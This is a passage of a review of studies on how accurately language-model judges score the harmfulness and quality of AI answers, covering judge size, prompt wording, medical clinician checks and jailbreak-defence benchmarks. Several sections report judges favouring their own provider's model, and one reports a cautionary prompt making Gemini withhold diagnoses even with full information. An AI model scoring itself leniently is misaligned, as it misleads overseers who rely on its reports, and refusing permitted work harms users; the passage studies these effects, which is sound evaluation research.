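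The combination of judge and prompt that found 90% of the serious errors also raised many false alarms, so it had the lowest chance-corrected agreement with the experts of all the combinations. A hospital that used it to estimate how often letters contain errors would get too high a figure. The combination could still be a sensible choice for deciding which letters a doctor should check.

At the other extreme, medgemma-27b, a model with extra medical training, found only 13% of the serious errors with the same rule-based prompt. Its size may partly explain this, but the medical training clearly didn't make up for it. The audit can't isolate the effect of size more precisely, partly because the researchers had to compress the larger models to fit their hardware, which may have made them worse judges.

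The audit also tested what would happen if a judge replaced the experts. For scores and comparisons, Pakull and colleagues chose one of the judges that agreed best with the experts, gpt-oss-120b with worked examples in its prompt. Its score differed from the expert panel's in 57% of cases. For any given criterion, the errors mostly went in one direction. For example, it rated discharge reports 1.3 points too high on conciseness and about half a point too low on thoroughness.

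In a separate task, the judge compared discharge summaries written by doctors with summaries written by a language model. It picked a different winner from the experts in 42% of comparisons. The totals look better:

| Preferred summary | Experts | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---:|---:|
| Written by a doctor | 84.6% | 66.3% |
| Written by a language model | 7.4% | 33.7% |
| Tie | 8.0% | 0% |

The experts and the judge both preferred the doctors' summaries overall, but the doctors' lead was 77 percentage points with the experts and 33 with the judge. Random mistakes do not fully explain this difference. When Pakull and colleagues swapped the order of the two texts, every judge that changed its verdict did so more often in favour of the language model's text. This bias left the ranking intact only because the doctors' lead was so large.

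More detailed instructions didn't reliably help the larger judges. Adding rules to the prompt made every judge's scores less accurate, and the larger models lost more accuracy. But in the trivia study, detailed guidelines slightly helped the best judges and hurt the weaker ones. So a comparison of large and small judges under one prompt may not hold under another.

### Judging which answer is safer

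Trivia answers and medical summaries can be judged by fairly clear standards. For safety, *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) provides the most direct comparison of judge sizes. It asked eleven judges, larger and smaller models from five families, which of two answers to a request was safer. Trained annotators had labelled the same 2,303 pairs, which covered subjects such as self-harm, misinformation and child sexual abuse material.

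The table shows one larger and one smaller judge from each family. The last two columns show how many percentage points one target model's win rate rose when the researchers added an apology to the start of each of its answers and changed nothing else.

| Family | Human agreement, larger judge | Human agreement, smaller judge | Effect of apology, larger judge | Effect of apology, smaller judge |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
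| Llama 3 (70B, 8B) | 71% | 66% | +6 | +12 |
| Claude 3 (Sonnet, Haiku) | 70% | 66% | +4 | +10 |
| Mistral (Large, 8x7B) | 68% | 65% | +1 | +5 |
| Command R (Plus, R) | 62% | 62% | +1 | −8 |
| GPT-4 (4o, 4o mini) | 68% | 69% | +13 | +12 |

In three families, the larger judge agreed with people 3 to 5 percentage points more often than the smaller one. In the other two, size made no clear difference. GPT-4 Turbo, the third judge from the GPT-4 family, agreed with people slightly less often than GPT-4o mini did. A majority vote of the five smaller judges agreed with people 70% of the time, close to the best single large judge.

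The subject of the pairs affected agreement more than the judge's size did. Llama 3 70B agreed with people on 78% of pairs about child sexual abuse material but only 59% of pairs about self-harm. Differences in the instructions probably lowered every judge's agreement with people. When two answers were equally safe, annotators were encouraged to choose the better-written one, whereas the judges were told to call a tie.

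The apology test directly measures differential error. An apology doesn't make harmful instructions less harmful, but it makes a judge more likely to prefer the model that apologises. With GPT-4o as the judge, two equally safe models that should each win 50% of comparisons could appear to win 63% and 37%. Larger judges were less affected in four of the five families, so greater size tended to protect comparisons between models in this test. The exception was GPT-4o, one of the judges researchers used most. Real models don't apologise before every answer, so the effect in an ordinary evaluation would usually be smaller.

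The order in which a judge saw the two answers had an even larger effect, up to 29 points. On this test, the larger judges in the Llama, Mistral and Command R families did worse than the smaller ones. Showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results largely removes the order effect, so it is less of a worry than the apology effect, which has no equally simple remedy.

*Safer or Luckier?* doesn't measure harm rates, because its judges only pick the safer of two answers and never have to decide whether either is harmful. In *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?*, Atil, Gupta and colleagues (2025) collected both kinds of judgement. Pairs of students graded three small models' answers to 984 prompts. They marked each answer as harmless or, if it was harmful, ranked it against the other models' answers to the same prompt. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B then did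 the same.

The students called 58% of Mistral 7B's answers harmful, 61% of MPT 7B's and 49% of StableLM 7B's. The judges called fewer answers harmful, and even the closest match, Sonnet's 56% for MPT, was 5 points too low. The 3B, 7B and 14B Qwen judges in the retrieval study made the opposite error and flagged far too many answers. Strong judges can evidently either overestimate or underestimate the harm rate.

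One likely reason for the low rates is that the judging prompt printed in the paper contains the three answers but not the request that produced them, which the students had seen. An answer such as "Yes, that should work if nobody is watching" looks harmless to a reader who doesn't know that the question was about robbing someone. If the judges saw only the answers, their errors are weak evidence of how well they would do with the full conversation.

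Atil and colleagues compared the order of answers using rank-biased overlap, which measures how far two rankings share the same top items and runs from 0 to 1. Sonnet scored 0.60 against the students, GPT-4o 0.57 and Llama 0.53. On 85 prompts that two of the researchers had also ranked, the students scored 0.66 against these experts, and the judges scored between 0.44 and 0.57. These scores are hard to interpret on their own, because even random orderings of three answers would overlap somewhat, but they suggest that the students' rankings were closer to the experts' than the judges' were.

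The overlap scores compare the three answers to one prompt at a time, so they measure agreement about individual answers. Despite the paper's title, they don't test whether the judges can rank the three models. The human ranking would also be a weak test of that. The students gave Mistral and MPT practically the same average harm score (1.013 and 1.014) and StableLM a clearly lower one (0.804). The only firm finding a judge could get right or wrong is that StableLM was the safest, and a judge that guessed would get that right one time in three.

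Researchers can catch some of a judge's errors without human labels by checking whether its verdicts contradict each other. Vishnubhotla and colleagues translated answers from English into five other languages and had six judges assess every version. On advice in areas such as finance, Claude Haiku 4.5's safety verdicts matched across languages about 80% of the time. If the translations preserved the meaning, at least one verdict in each mismatched pair was wrong, so the judge's average error rate across the languages was at least about 10%.

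A consistent judge isn't necessarily accurate, though. GPT-4o mini, which had also written the original answers, got a perfect consistency score because it gave each of these advice answers the same safety label in all six languages. A judge that approved everything would score just as well, so this test can rule out some bad judges but can't show that a larger judge is more accurate than a smaller one.

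### What size predicts

Size is a moderately good guide to how closely a judge's scores match human scores when the judges come from the same generation of the same family and the smaller one has fewer than about 30 billion parameters. Even then, the larger judge is sometimes further off. In the trivia study, Llama-2 70B was about 10 points from the human scores on average and Llama-2 13B about 5. Above that size, or between families, parameter count is a poor basis for choosing a judge. Training explains more of the difference, as the two Qwen3-235B judges and the wide spread among 7B and 8B judges show.

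A judge's size predicts much less about how well it ranks models. In the trivia study, the Llama-2 judges with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters put three, two and four pairs of models in the wrong order, respectively. In the two newer Llama generations, the 70B judges got two pairs wrong and the 8B judges four, but a difference of two pairs among nine models could easily be chance. Most of the nine models were also far apart, so a larger judge had little room to improve the order.

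These studies do not establish how judge size affects the ranking of models by harm. That would require judges of several sizes to grade the same answers from many target models, with enough human labels to give each target a reliable harm rate. The retrieval study with the three Qwen judges came closest to this design but published no ranking of targets for its largest judge. The other safety studies either compare pairs of answers or cover only three models.

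The judges in these studies are also mostly from 2023 to 2025. Han and Kim tested newer ones and found that Claude Haiku 4.5 matched users' votes better than Claude Opus 5.5 did, which gives no reason to trust the newest and largest judge without a check. A developer choosing between two judges would learn more from a few hundred human labels, spread across the models being compared, than from either judge's size. Those labels would show whether a judge's errors affect every model equally, which the general benchmarks can't show for a new set of models.

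## The same answers scored by several judges

Human labels are expensive, so researchers often test a judge by having a second judge score the same stored answers from the target models and checking whether the conclusion changes. Any change must come from the judging, because the answers are identical. The test shows whether a conclusion depends on the judge, but not whether it is right.

### What a second judge can reveal

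Disagreement between judges is more informative than agreement. If two judges rank two models in opposite orders, and the gaps are too large to be noise, at least one judge is wrong. If they agree, they may both be right or share a mistake.

In an earlier invented example, model A had a true harm rate of 5% and model B had 10%, but a judge ranked A as more harmful because it wrongly flagged more of A's safe answers. Suppose a second judge has a milder form of the same weakness and wrongly flags 12% of A's safe answers and 4% of B's. It would report harm rates of 15.9% for A and 12.6% for B. Both judges would therefore agree on the wrong order. This is a realistic risk because Kim and colleagues found that accurate models tend to share mistakes.

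A second judge can sometimes reveal differential error without human labels. If both judges have constant error, each judge's rates are a linear function of the true rates, and therefore of the other judge's rates. Switching judges then multiplies every gap between models by the same factor, the ratio of the judges' Youden's indices. If the two judges' rates, plotted against each other, fall far from a straight line, at least one judge has differential error, but the comparison can't show which.

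A difference between judges' harm rates that varies from model to model is weaker evidence. Suppose two judges have the same false-positive rate but Youden's indices of 0.9 and 0.6. Their measured harm rates would differ by 1.5 percentage points for a model with a true harm rate of 5% and by 15 points for one with a true rate of 50%, even though each judge's error rates are the same for both models.

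### One defence, scored by a smaller and a larger judge

In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) studied defences for models that accept text and images. They scored the answers with GPT-5-nano, then rescored the same answers with GPT-5-mini, a larger model from the same family. The table gives harm rates for one type of request, first with one defence inactive and then with it active. Each rate covers 100 requests.

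| Target model | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5-mini | Drop, nano | Drop, mini |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67% → 27% | 65% → 25% | 40 | 40 |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% → 4% | 54% → 4% | 58 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 59% → 13% | 39% → 10% | 46 | 29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56% → 41% | 52% → 28% | 15 | 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55% → 26% | 42% → 17% | 29 | 25 |

The larger judge's harm rates were 6.8 points lower on average over 60 combinations of model, defence and type of request. The difference was about 12 points without a defence and 2 points or less for a defence that had already brought harm close to zero. As a result, the measured benefit of defences was usually smaller with the larger judge. In the paper's ten comparisons for the defence in the table, the average drop in harm rate was 42 points with GPT-5-nano and 37 with GPT-5-mini.

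According to both judges, the defence reduced harm in nine of those ten comparisons. In the tenth, the harm rate was already 1% according to one judge and 0% according to the other, so there was almost nothing to reduce.

The ranking of the target models was less stable. With the defence inactive, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was the third most harmful of the five models according to GPT-5-nano and the safest according to GPT-5-mini. Changing the judge reversed the order of two of the ten pairs of models but did not change the direction of any of the five within-model comparisons. Several of GPT-5-nano's rates were only a few points apart, so chance may have contributed to the reversals. Constant error would have changed all the drops by about the same factor, but chance may also explain much of the variation in them.

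The within-model comparisons were easier to get right because the defence had such a large effect. It rewrites answers that it flags as unsafe, and in the paper's worked example it produces a plain refusal, which almost any judge would rate as safe. A developer comparing two similar system prompts would not have such a large difference to detect.

Zhang, Guan and colleagues also had three judges from other model families or generations rescore the answers alongside GPT-5-nano. On the type of request where the judges disagreed most, all four found a statistically significant reduction in harm, but their harm rates differed by a factor of two to four. The judges disagreed about answers that contained working code but not the harmful content the user had asked for. Zhang, Guan and colleagues think no judge-independent verdict exists for such answers, so they rely on the direction of the change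 and warn readers not to compare their harm rates with those in papers that used a different judge.

Some disagreement between judges is noise. One target model happened to give the same 100 answers in two runs. A judge that scored both runs changed 3 of its 100 verdicts on one type of request and 7 on another, although the overall harm rate moved by only 1 point in each case.

GPT-5-mini's lower rates resemble the results of the retrieval study, where the 14B Qwen judge flagged fewer answers than the smaller judges and came closer to the human rate. But this comparison has no human labels, so GPT-5-mini's rates could equally be too low, like those of Atil and colleagues' strong judges, which labeled fewer answers harmful than people did.

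### Three judges, one order and no agreed level

*K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026), a test of scientific work, shows that judges can agree closely on how models rank while disagreeing about how high their scores should be. Nine models each carried out 178 requests from users of a scientific assistant. Three judges scored each of the 1,602 results from 0 to 10, where 8 meant a scientist would accept the work with minor edits.

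| Judge | Average score | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Models averaging at least 8 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.37 | 6.40 | 7.90 | 0 |
| Grok 4.5 | 6.24 | 8.15 | 8.01 | 2 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 6.38 | 8.29 | 8.20 | 2 |

Kendall's W for the three rankings of the nine models was 0.955, which corresponds to an average rho of 0.93 between pairs of judges. The judges still disagreed about which model was best and whether any model was good enough.

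One judge's favouritism probably contributed to the second disagreement. GPT-5.6 Sol was both a judge and one of the models being tested. It scored its own work about 0.2 points lower than the other two judges did, but it scored the other eight models about 1.0 point lower on average. It ranked itself first and GPT-5.6 Luna, another OpenAI model, second, while the other judges ranked Claude Opus 5 first and Luna fourth. The judges didn't know which model had produced each result, but they may have recognised the writing style. Grok 4.5 was also both a judge and a tested model, and it showed almost no favouritism. Brueckner and colleagues leave the top place undecided.

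A majority vote would not have settled the success rate either. GPT-5.6 Sol judged 22% of the results fully successful, and Qwen3.8-Max judged 49% fully successful. The judges split two to one in favor of accepting 335 results, and GPT-5.6 Sol was the dissenter on 311 of them. The majority verdict therefore mostly reflected the standard of the two lenient judges. No human scored any of the results, so nobody knows whether the strict judge or the lenient ones were closer to a scientist's judgment.

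The judges' scores were furthest apart on scientific accuracy and closest on how clearly the work was presented. Harmfulness, like scientific accuracy, requires judging an answer's substance, so harm judges may differ in how high they score at least as much as these judges did on accuracy.

### Judges that agree with each other more than with experts

*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) compared several judges and had experts check them. In the benchmark, models write military planning briefs, and a judge marks each brief against a list of pass-or-fail requirements. GPT-5.6 was the main judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 used the same prompt to regrade 216 briefs written by ten models.

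The main judge's ranking of the ten models had a rho of 0.92 with Gemini's and 0.94 with Opus's, and the Gemini and Opus rankings had a rho of 0.89 with each other. Gemini and Opus were both more lenient than the main judge, by what the paper calls a roughly constant offset. On a scale where a perfect brief scores 1, Gemini's scores were higher by 0.01 to 0.08, depending on the model, and Opus's by 0.06 to 0.12. The offset was constant enough to keep good models above bad ones, but many models' scores differed by less than the offset varied. GPT-6 Astra, for example, came third with the main judge and first with Gemini.

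Before the judges graded any of these briefs, four trained military planners graded 190 items from a separate sample of ten briefs. Of those items, 164 had a majority verdict. The first row below comes from the 216 briefs, and the other rows come from the earlier sample.

| Comparison | Kappa |
|---|---:|
| Judges with one another | 0.61 to 0.70 |
| Experts with one another, average | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.6 with the expert majority | 0.54 |
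| Gemini 3.1 Pro with the expert majority | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 5 with the expert majority | 0.34 |

The judges agreed with one another more than any of them agreed with the experts, as did the 3B and 7B judges in the retrieval study. In this study, disagreement among the experts explains part of the gap, because noisy labels lower every judge's kappa with the experts. The judges may also read the requirements similarly to one another but differently from the experts. Based only on agreement between judges, Claude Opus 5 would have seemed about as reliable as GPT-5.6.

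The main judge's 0.54 may slightly overstate its agreement with the experts, because Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues chose its prompt using the same expert labels. Agreement was much weaker on items that described a mistake to avoid (kappa 0.21 to 0.37) than on items that described what a good brief should contain (0.49 to 0.83). Judging the mistake items is closer to judging harm, although their confusing wording accounted for some of the disagreement. Ten briefs are too few to show whether the experts would have ranked the ten models in the same order as the judges.

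### Harm benchmarks with a second judge

*UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested the safety of models that can produce both text and images. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5-nano and Qwen2.5-VL-72B rated each answer from 0 to 3, and their ratings were averaged. Three people rated a subset of the answers on the same scale, and their average ratings had a Pearson correlation of 0.962 with the judges'.

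This is better evidence than agreement between judges alone, but it doesn't show whether the scores are at the right level, because Pearson's r would be just as high if the judges were consistently too strict. Safe refusals also automatically received a 0 and all other answers at least a 1, so the correlation may partly come from recognising refusals, which is easy. *UniSAFE* reports that the judges' ratings correlate strongly with one another and concludes that a single judge would be enough. But the human check covered the average of three judges, whose individual errors may partly cancel out. All three also belong to model families that the benchmark tests, so a single judge could show the favouritism found in *K-Bench*.

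In the largest comparison by number of target models, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) scored 79 models with two judges (*Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*). One judge was a program that counted an answer as a successful attack if it had at least ten characters and contained none of 30 common refusal phrases. The other was GPT-4o mini, which scored each model's answers to 493 prompts.

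The two sets of rates had a rho of 0.87 and a Pearson's r of 0.86. The program doesn't assess harm, and would count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer was harmless or nonsensical. The correlation therefore mostly means that models which refuse less also tend to give more harmful answers.

With 79 models, a rho of 0.87 is clearly not due to chance, but it still leaves room for the two judges to order many pairs of models differently. If the harm rates were roughly normally distributed, this rho would correspond to a tau of about 0.69, and the judges would disagree on the order of about one pair in six. A very crude judge can therefore identify the safest and most harmful models in a large, varied group but still be unreliable for choosing between two similar ones.

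### A 13B judge and a 2B judge on five million answers

The offset between judges sometimes varies with the target model and the type of attack. In *Position* (2026), Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues compared two widely used harm judges on 5,269,564 answers: the HarmBench classifier, built on a 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 model, and a StrongREJECT judge, built on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. The difference between their attack success rates reached 24% depending on the target model and 25% depending on the type of attack.

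All the target models in the paper's main illustration were versions of Mistral 7B, so a difference in base model can't explain the variation. Safety training can change how a model writes as well as how often it complies, and the judges may never have seen answers in the new style. Beyer and colleagues cite Hughes and colleagues (2025), who found that judges wrongly flag more answers from models with one such defence, called circuit breakers, than from ordinary models. This differential error could hide some of the defence's benefit.

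Some of the variation between the 13B and 2B judges could still come from constant error, if the target models' true harm rates were far apart. The comparison is also weak evidence about the effect of judge size, because the two judges differ in model family, training data and output, with one giving a yes-or-no verdict and the other a score. It also doesn't show which judge was closer to human labels. Beyer and colleagues recommend reporting several judges' results and having people check about 100 answers whenever a paper introduces a new attack or defence.

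### One judge, twelve prompts

Judges also often have their own prompts, and changing the prompt can affect the results as much as changing the judge. Zhang tested the effect of the prompt by having one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, score the same answers with twelve prompts. Half the prompts told it to break each answer into separate claims and assess them one by one, and the other half asked for an overall verdict. Half of each group also gave it the role of an experienced safety expert. Zhang wrote three versions of each of the four combinations.

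Small changes in wording caused most of the 24.2-point range in DeepSeek V3's harm rate across the twelve prompts. The rate was 20.3% with a system prompt to "assess" answers for potential harmfulness and 37.5% with one to "determine" whether they contained harmful content. Both prompts required an overall verdict and gave the judge no role.

Copyright requests accounted for most of the instability. Their harm rate moved by 39.6 points, while no other category moved by more than 5.4. They made up a quarter of the benchmark, so they alone could move the overall harm rate by about 10 points, and the average rate for the six target models moved by about 12. People disagree about when a paraphrase of a protected text becomes a copy, so a small change in wording may easily change the judge's verdict. On chemical and biological weapons, where the verdict matters more, the rate moved by only 4.3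 points.

The ranking of the models varied less between prompts than their harm rates did. The average tau between two prompts was 0.89, which means they gave opposite orders for about one of the 15 pairs of models. To find the unstable pairs, Zhang resampled the requests 1,000 times and counted how often any two of the twelve prompts gave opposite orders for a pair. The two middle columns are calculated from the published harm rates.

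| Pair of target models | Average gap (points) | Prompts that reversed the usual order | Resamples with a disagreement |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.9 | 2 of 12 | 83.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.7 | 1 of 12 | 67.9% |
| GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5 | 6.0 | 0 of 12 | 55.8% |
| GPT-4.1 and MiniMax M2 | 2.9 | 0 of 12 | 51.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2 | 8.9 | 0 of 12 | 16.5% |
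| GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.7 | 0 of 12 | 11.7% |
| GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 | 5.6 | 0 of 12 | 11.1% |
| Each of the other eight pairs | over 10 | 0 of 12 | 1.0% or less |

The percentages in the last column look high partly because it counts as a disagreement if even one of the twelve prompts puts the models in a different order. Only two of the twelve prompts reversed GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the full set of requests, so the 83.6% for that pair doesn't mean that a new prompt would probably reverse them.

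Every pair of models with an average gap of more than 10 points was stable. DeepSeek V3 was the most harmful model with all twelve prompts and in nearly every resample. MiniMax M2 had the lowest harm rate, or tied for it, with every prompt, but its order relative to GPT-4.1 was uncertain in about half the resamples. The table therefore doesn't fully support Zhang's claim that MiniMax M2's place as the safest model was as stable as DeepSeek V3's place as the most harmful.

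### When a new prompt looks like a stricter judge

Zhang then divided the same twelve prompts among three judges, giving four each to Claude Sonnet 4.6, MiniMax M2 and GLM-5. The average tau fell from 0.89 to 0.74, so two rankings now disagreed on about two of the 15 pairs. Since the prompts hadn't changed, the change of judges probably caused the extra disagreement.

The design can't show directly how the judges differ, because each had different prompts. GLM-5 reported an average harm rate of 14.2%, compared with 8.6% for MiniMax M2 and 7.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and so appears to be much the strictest. But the first experiment had already tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 with all twelve prompts, which allows a fairer comparison:

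| Prompts | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Other judge |
|---|---:|---:|
| The four that GLM-5 used | 17.0% | 14.2% |
| The four that MiniMax M2 used | 11.6% | 8.6% |

With the same prompts, GLM-5 flagged fewer answers than Claude Sonnet 4.6 did. GLM-5 had looked strict only because it received the four prompts that also made Claude Sonnet 4.6 strictest.

If a large judge and a small one used different prompts, a difference of 5 or 10 points between their scores could come entirely from the wording. A different threshold could have a similar effect, as it did in Wan and colleagues' study. A comparison of judge sizes is therefore interpretable only if the judges use the same prompt and threshold.

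A single shared prompt may still suit one judge better than the other, as it did in Pakull and colleagues' hospital study. A better design would have a large and a small judge from the same family each score every answer with each of several prompts. Zhang proposes this kind of fully crossed design for future work, along with human labels for the answers on which the prompts disagree.

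## Clinicians checking what judges call unsafe

In three medical studies from 2026, doctors or therapists labelled answers that several judges had also graded, so their labels could help settle disagreements between the judges.

Medicine is a hard test for a judge model because seriously unsafe answers can be rare and only experts can supply the reference labels. A hospital also needs to know the absolute harm rate, not just the ranking, because even the safest chatbot may not be safe enough for patients.

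Judges agree closely with clinicians when the outcome is common and easy to recognise. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), two doctors and a panel of three judges decided whether models had given in to simulated emergency patients. The models gave in during about 45% of 95 conversations, and the panel's kappa was 0.96 with one doctor and 0.94 with the other. But the panel never used a rarer label, "avoidance", which one doctor gave to 5% of the conversations and the other to 11%. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) graded health assistants on six qualities, and clinicians and a panel of judges agreed least often about clinical safety.

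### A prompt against overconfident answers

*Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, 2026) tested a prompt meant to stop models from giving firm medical advice without enough information. The prompt instructed models to list the evidence they had and lacked, and to avoid a definite diagnosis or treatment if the evidence was insufficient. Four models each answered 300 medical questions twice, once with a standard prompt and once with this one added. An answer counted as unsafe if it gave a definite diagnosis or plan despite insufficient or contradictory information, without admitting uncertainty or asking for what was missing.

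The main judge was GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model. The table gives the harm rates based on its judgments. The last column comes from a separate test on cases with complete information, in which GPT-5.4-mini judged whether the diagnosis was correct.

| Target model | Standard prompt | Added prompt | Drop (points) | Change in correct diagnoses (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.3% | 15.3% | 43.0 | −7 |
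| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.7% | 50.7% | 30.0 | −58 |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.3% | 27.0% | 19.3 | −2 |
| Grok 4.3 | 12.0% | 5.7% | 6.3 | −10 |
| All four | 49.3% | 24.7% | 24.7 | −30 |

Nano rated every model as safer with the prompt. A developer would still have good reason not to use the prompt with Gemini, which mostly stopped giving diagnoses even when it had all the information.

Claude Sonnet 5, a judge from another company, then rescored the same answers. Its scores also showed that the prompt helped overall, but by 13.1 points instead of 24.7. The paper doesn't give Sonnet's result for each model, so the second judge confirmed the within-model comparison only for the four models combined. In a smaller test with contradictory evidence, the two judges disagreed about Gemini. The prompt made Gemini worse according to nano's scores and better according to Sonnet's.

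Sonnet's drop was smaller than nano's in absolute terms but larger in relative terms. The two judges' published agreement figures imply that Sonnet flagged only about 7% of the answers that both judges scored, while nano flagged 39%. They also imply that Sonnet's harm rate was at most about 17% with the standard prompt and 4% with the added one. By Sonnet's count, the added prompt therefore removed at least three-quarters of the unsafe answers, compared with half by nano's.

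### What the physicians decided

Three physicians labelled 120 of the answers without knowing which model, prompt or judge verdict went with each. A majority of them called 8 answers (6.7%) unsafe, while nano flagged 44%. Nano flagged all 8, but only 15% of its flags were correct, and it wrongly flagged about 40% of the safe answers.

Some of nano's false alarms are apparent even without the physicians' reviews. The study defines a firm diagnosis as unsafe only when the information is insufficient or contradictory. Yet with the standard prompt, nano flagged 64% of answers to diagnostic cases with full information, more than the 55% it flagged when test results were missing.

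Nano's error rate also varied between models. A judge that wrongly flagged 40% of every model's safe answers would have reported a harm rate of at least 40% for Grok, but nano reported 12%. Its ranking of the four models may therefore reflect how they write as much as how safe they are.

The added prompt probably changed nano's error rates too. Afrasyab balanced the 120 answers across models and prompts, so with a human rate of 6.7%, the true drop could be at most about 13 points. If nano's error rates had stayed the same, it would have measured a drop of about 8 points, but it measured 24.7. Even if the human rate were 12.6%, about the highest consistent with 8 unsafe answers in 120, nano would have measured a drop of only 15 points. Nano must have wrongly flagged fewer safe answers once the prompt made models more cautious, which exaggerated the prompt's benefit in absolute terms.

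To settle the disagreement between the judges, the physicians also reviewed 90 answers, chosen to include many that nano had labeled unsafe and Sonnet had labeled safe. Afrasyab excluded from this round the labels of one physician, who had rated 88% of the answers unsafe, up from 6% in the first round, and had given nearly identical reasons for 79 of the 90. The other two physicians agreed with Sonnet on all 46 disputed answers that they could judge.

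This is strong evidence that nano flags too many answers, but weak evidence that Sonnet catches the unsafe ones. In all 46 disputes, the clinicians would also have agreed with a judge that called every answer safe. Given this result, nano could still be right in as many as 8% of such disputes. Sonnet would then have missed about 90 unsafe answers among the 1,147 that only nano flagged, compared with the roughly 250 answers Sonnet did flag.

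### Enriched samples

Sensitivity is hard to measure when harm is rare, because it is calculated only from the harmful answers. To measure a sensitivity of 85% to within 10 points either way, researchers need about 50 harmful answers. At a harm rate of 6.7%, experts would have to label about 750 answers to find that many.

An enriched sample reduces this work by including more answers that are likely to be harmful. The selection must not depend on the judge being tested. If researchers picked only answers that the judge had flagged, they would never see the harmful ones it had missed, and its measured sensitivity would always be 100%.

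Afrasyab therefore chose 72 further answers by the type of question and prompt, without looking at any judge's labels. All the questions lacked information, and some of the prompts ordered the model to commit to a definite answer. The physicians could judge 66 of these answers, and the majority called 6 of them (9.1%) unsafe, a rate barely higher than in the first sample.

Nano flagged all 6 unsafe answers, but the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity is 61% to 100%. If one physician's objection is enough to count an answer as unsafe, nano flagged 7 of 8. Seven of those 8 answers came from the prompt that required a definite answer, so the sample is weak evidence of whether nano would detect less obvious harm. Sonnet scored only 44 of the 66 answers, and only one of those was unsafe, so its sensitivity remains unknown.

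An enriched sample also can't show how often a judge's warnings would be correct in ordinary use, because its share of harmful answers is artificial. In this sample, 18% of nano's warnings were correct. If its error rates stayed the same and only 1% of answers were harmful, about 2% of its warnings would be correct.

### Judges that were too lenient

In Afrasyab (2026), *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, the judges made the opposite mistake. The study deleted the second half of the user's last message in each of 50 health conversations. The same four target models answered, then judged all 200 answers. An answer counted as unsafe if it was confident and definite, as if nothing were missing.

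Two independent clinicians and Afrasyab, who is a physician, labelled 50 of these answers without seeing the model's name or the judges' verdicts. At least two of the three called 23 answers (46%) unsafe.

| Judge | Harm rate | Unsafe answers caught | Safe answers flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | 16% | 7 of 23 | 1 of 27 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20% | 7 of 23 | 3 of 27 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 28% | 11 of 23 | 3 of 27 |
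| Grok 4.3 | 34% | 13 of 23 | 4 of 27 |

All four judges missed many answers that the majority considered unsafe. But how lenient they were depends on whose labels count as correct. One independent clinician called 48% of the answers unsafe and the other 30%, and Grok's 34% falls between them. The majority is close to the stricter clinician, who agreed with Afrasyab on 47 of the 50 answers. Afrasyab suggests that the two clinicians may follow different policies. One may expect a chatbot to ask for the missing details first, while the other may accept conditional advice that admits uncertainty.

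The truncated messages caused some of the difficulty. The 50 labelled answers came from 33 messages, 24 of which broke off mid-word. Seven were requests for rewriting or administrative help, where medical caution may not be the right standard. But the gap between judges and humans was wider on clinical questions that really lacked information, so these flawed items don't explain the leniency.

A judge that is strict on one medical task may be lenient on another. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) compared the scores that judges and physicians gave for the quality of clinical reasoning. On one set of published cases, Claude Opus 4.6 gave an average score of 71%, while physicians gave 88%. On emergency cases, it gave 82% and physicians gave 78%. Adding 17 points to Claude's scores on both tasks would match the physicians' average on the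 published cases but move the emergency average further from theirs.

### Judges and models from the same provider

The missing-information study also tested whether judges favour models from their own company. The table gives each target model's harm rate on the 50 conversations according to each judge.

| Target model | GPT-5.5 as judge | Opus 4.8 as judge | Grok 4.3 as judge | Gemini 3.5 Flash as judge |
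|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% | 6% | 10% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14% | 22% | 33% | 36% |
| Grok 4.3 | 16% | 22% | 26% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 28% | 28% | 44% | 28% |

GPT-5.5 was the second-safest model when it was the only judge. When Afrasyab averaged only the judges from other providers, GPT-5.5's harm rate rose to 30% and it fell behind Grok, which had 21%. The paper calls this a move from second-best to near-worst, but there were only four models, and GPT-5.5 moved from second to third.

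That comparison also exaggerates the change because it scores the two models with different judges, removing the most lenient one for GPT-5.5 and the strictest one for Grok. Of the two judges outside this pair, Opus gave both models 22%, and Gemini scored GPT-5.5 10 points worse than Grok, a difference of 5 answers out of 50. GPT-5.5's lead under its own judging was a single answer. The data give good reason to distrust that lead but don't establish that Grok is safer. The clinicians labelled only 12 or 13 answers per model, too few to settle the question.

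GPT-5.5 passed its own answers 16 points more often than the other judges did. Part of this gap arose because it also judged other models' answers leniently. Adjusting for that reduces the gap to about 11 points, and the confidence interval for GPT-5.5 alone includes zero.

A permutation test across all four providers found some favouritism, with a p-value of 0.04. The test compared the real pairing of judges and models with all 24 possible pairings, so the lowest p-value it could have given was 1 in 24, or about 0.04. Because each provider had only one model, the test can't distinguish a preference for a company's own model from a preference for a familiar style.

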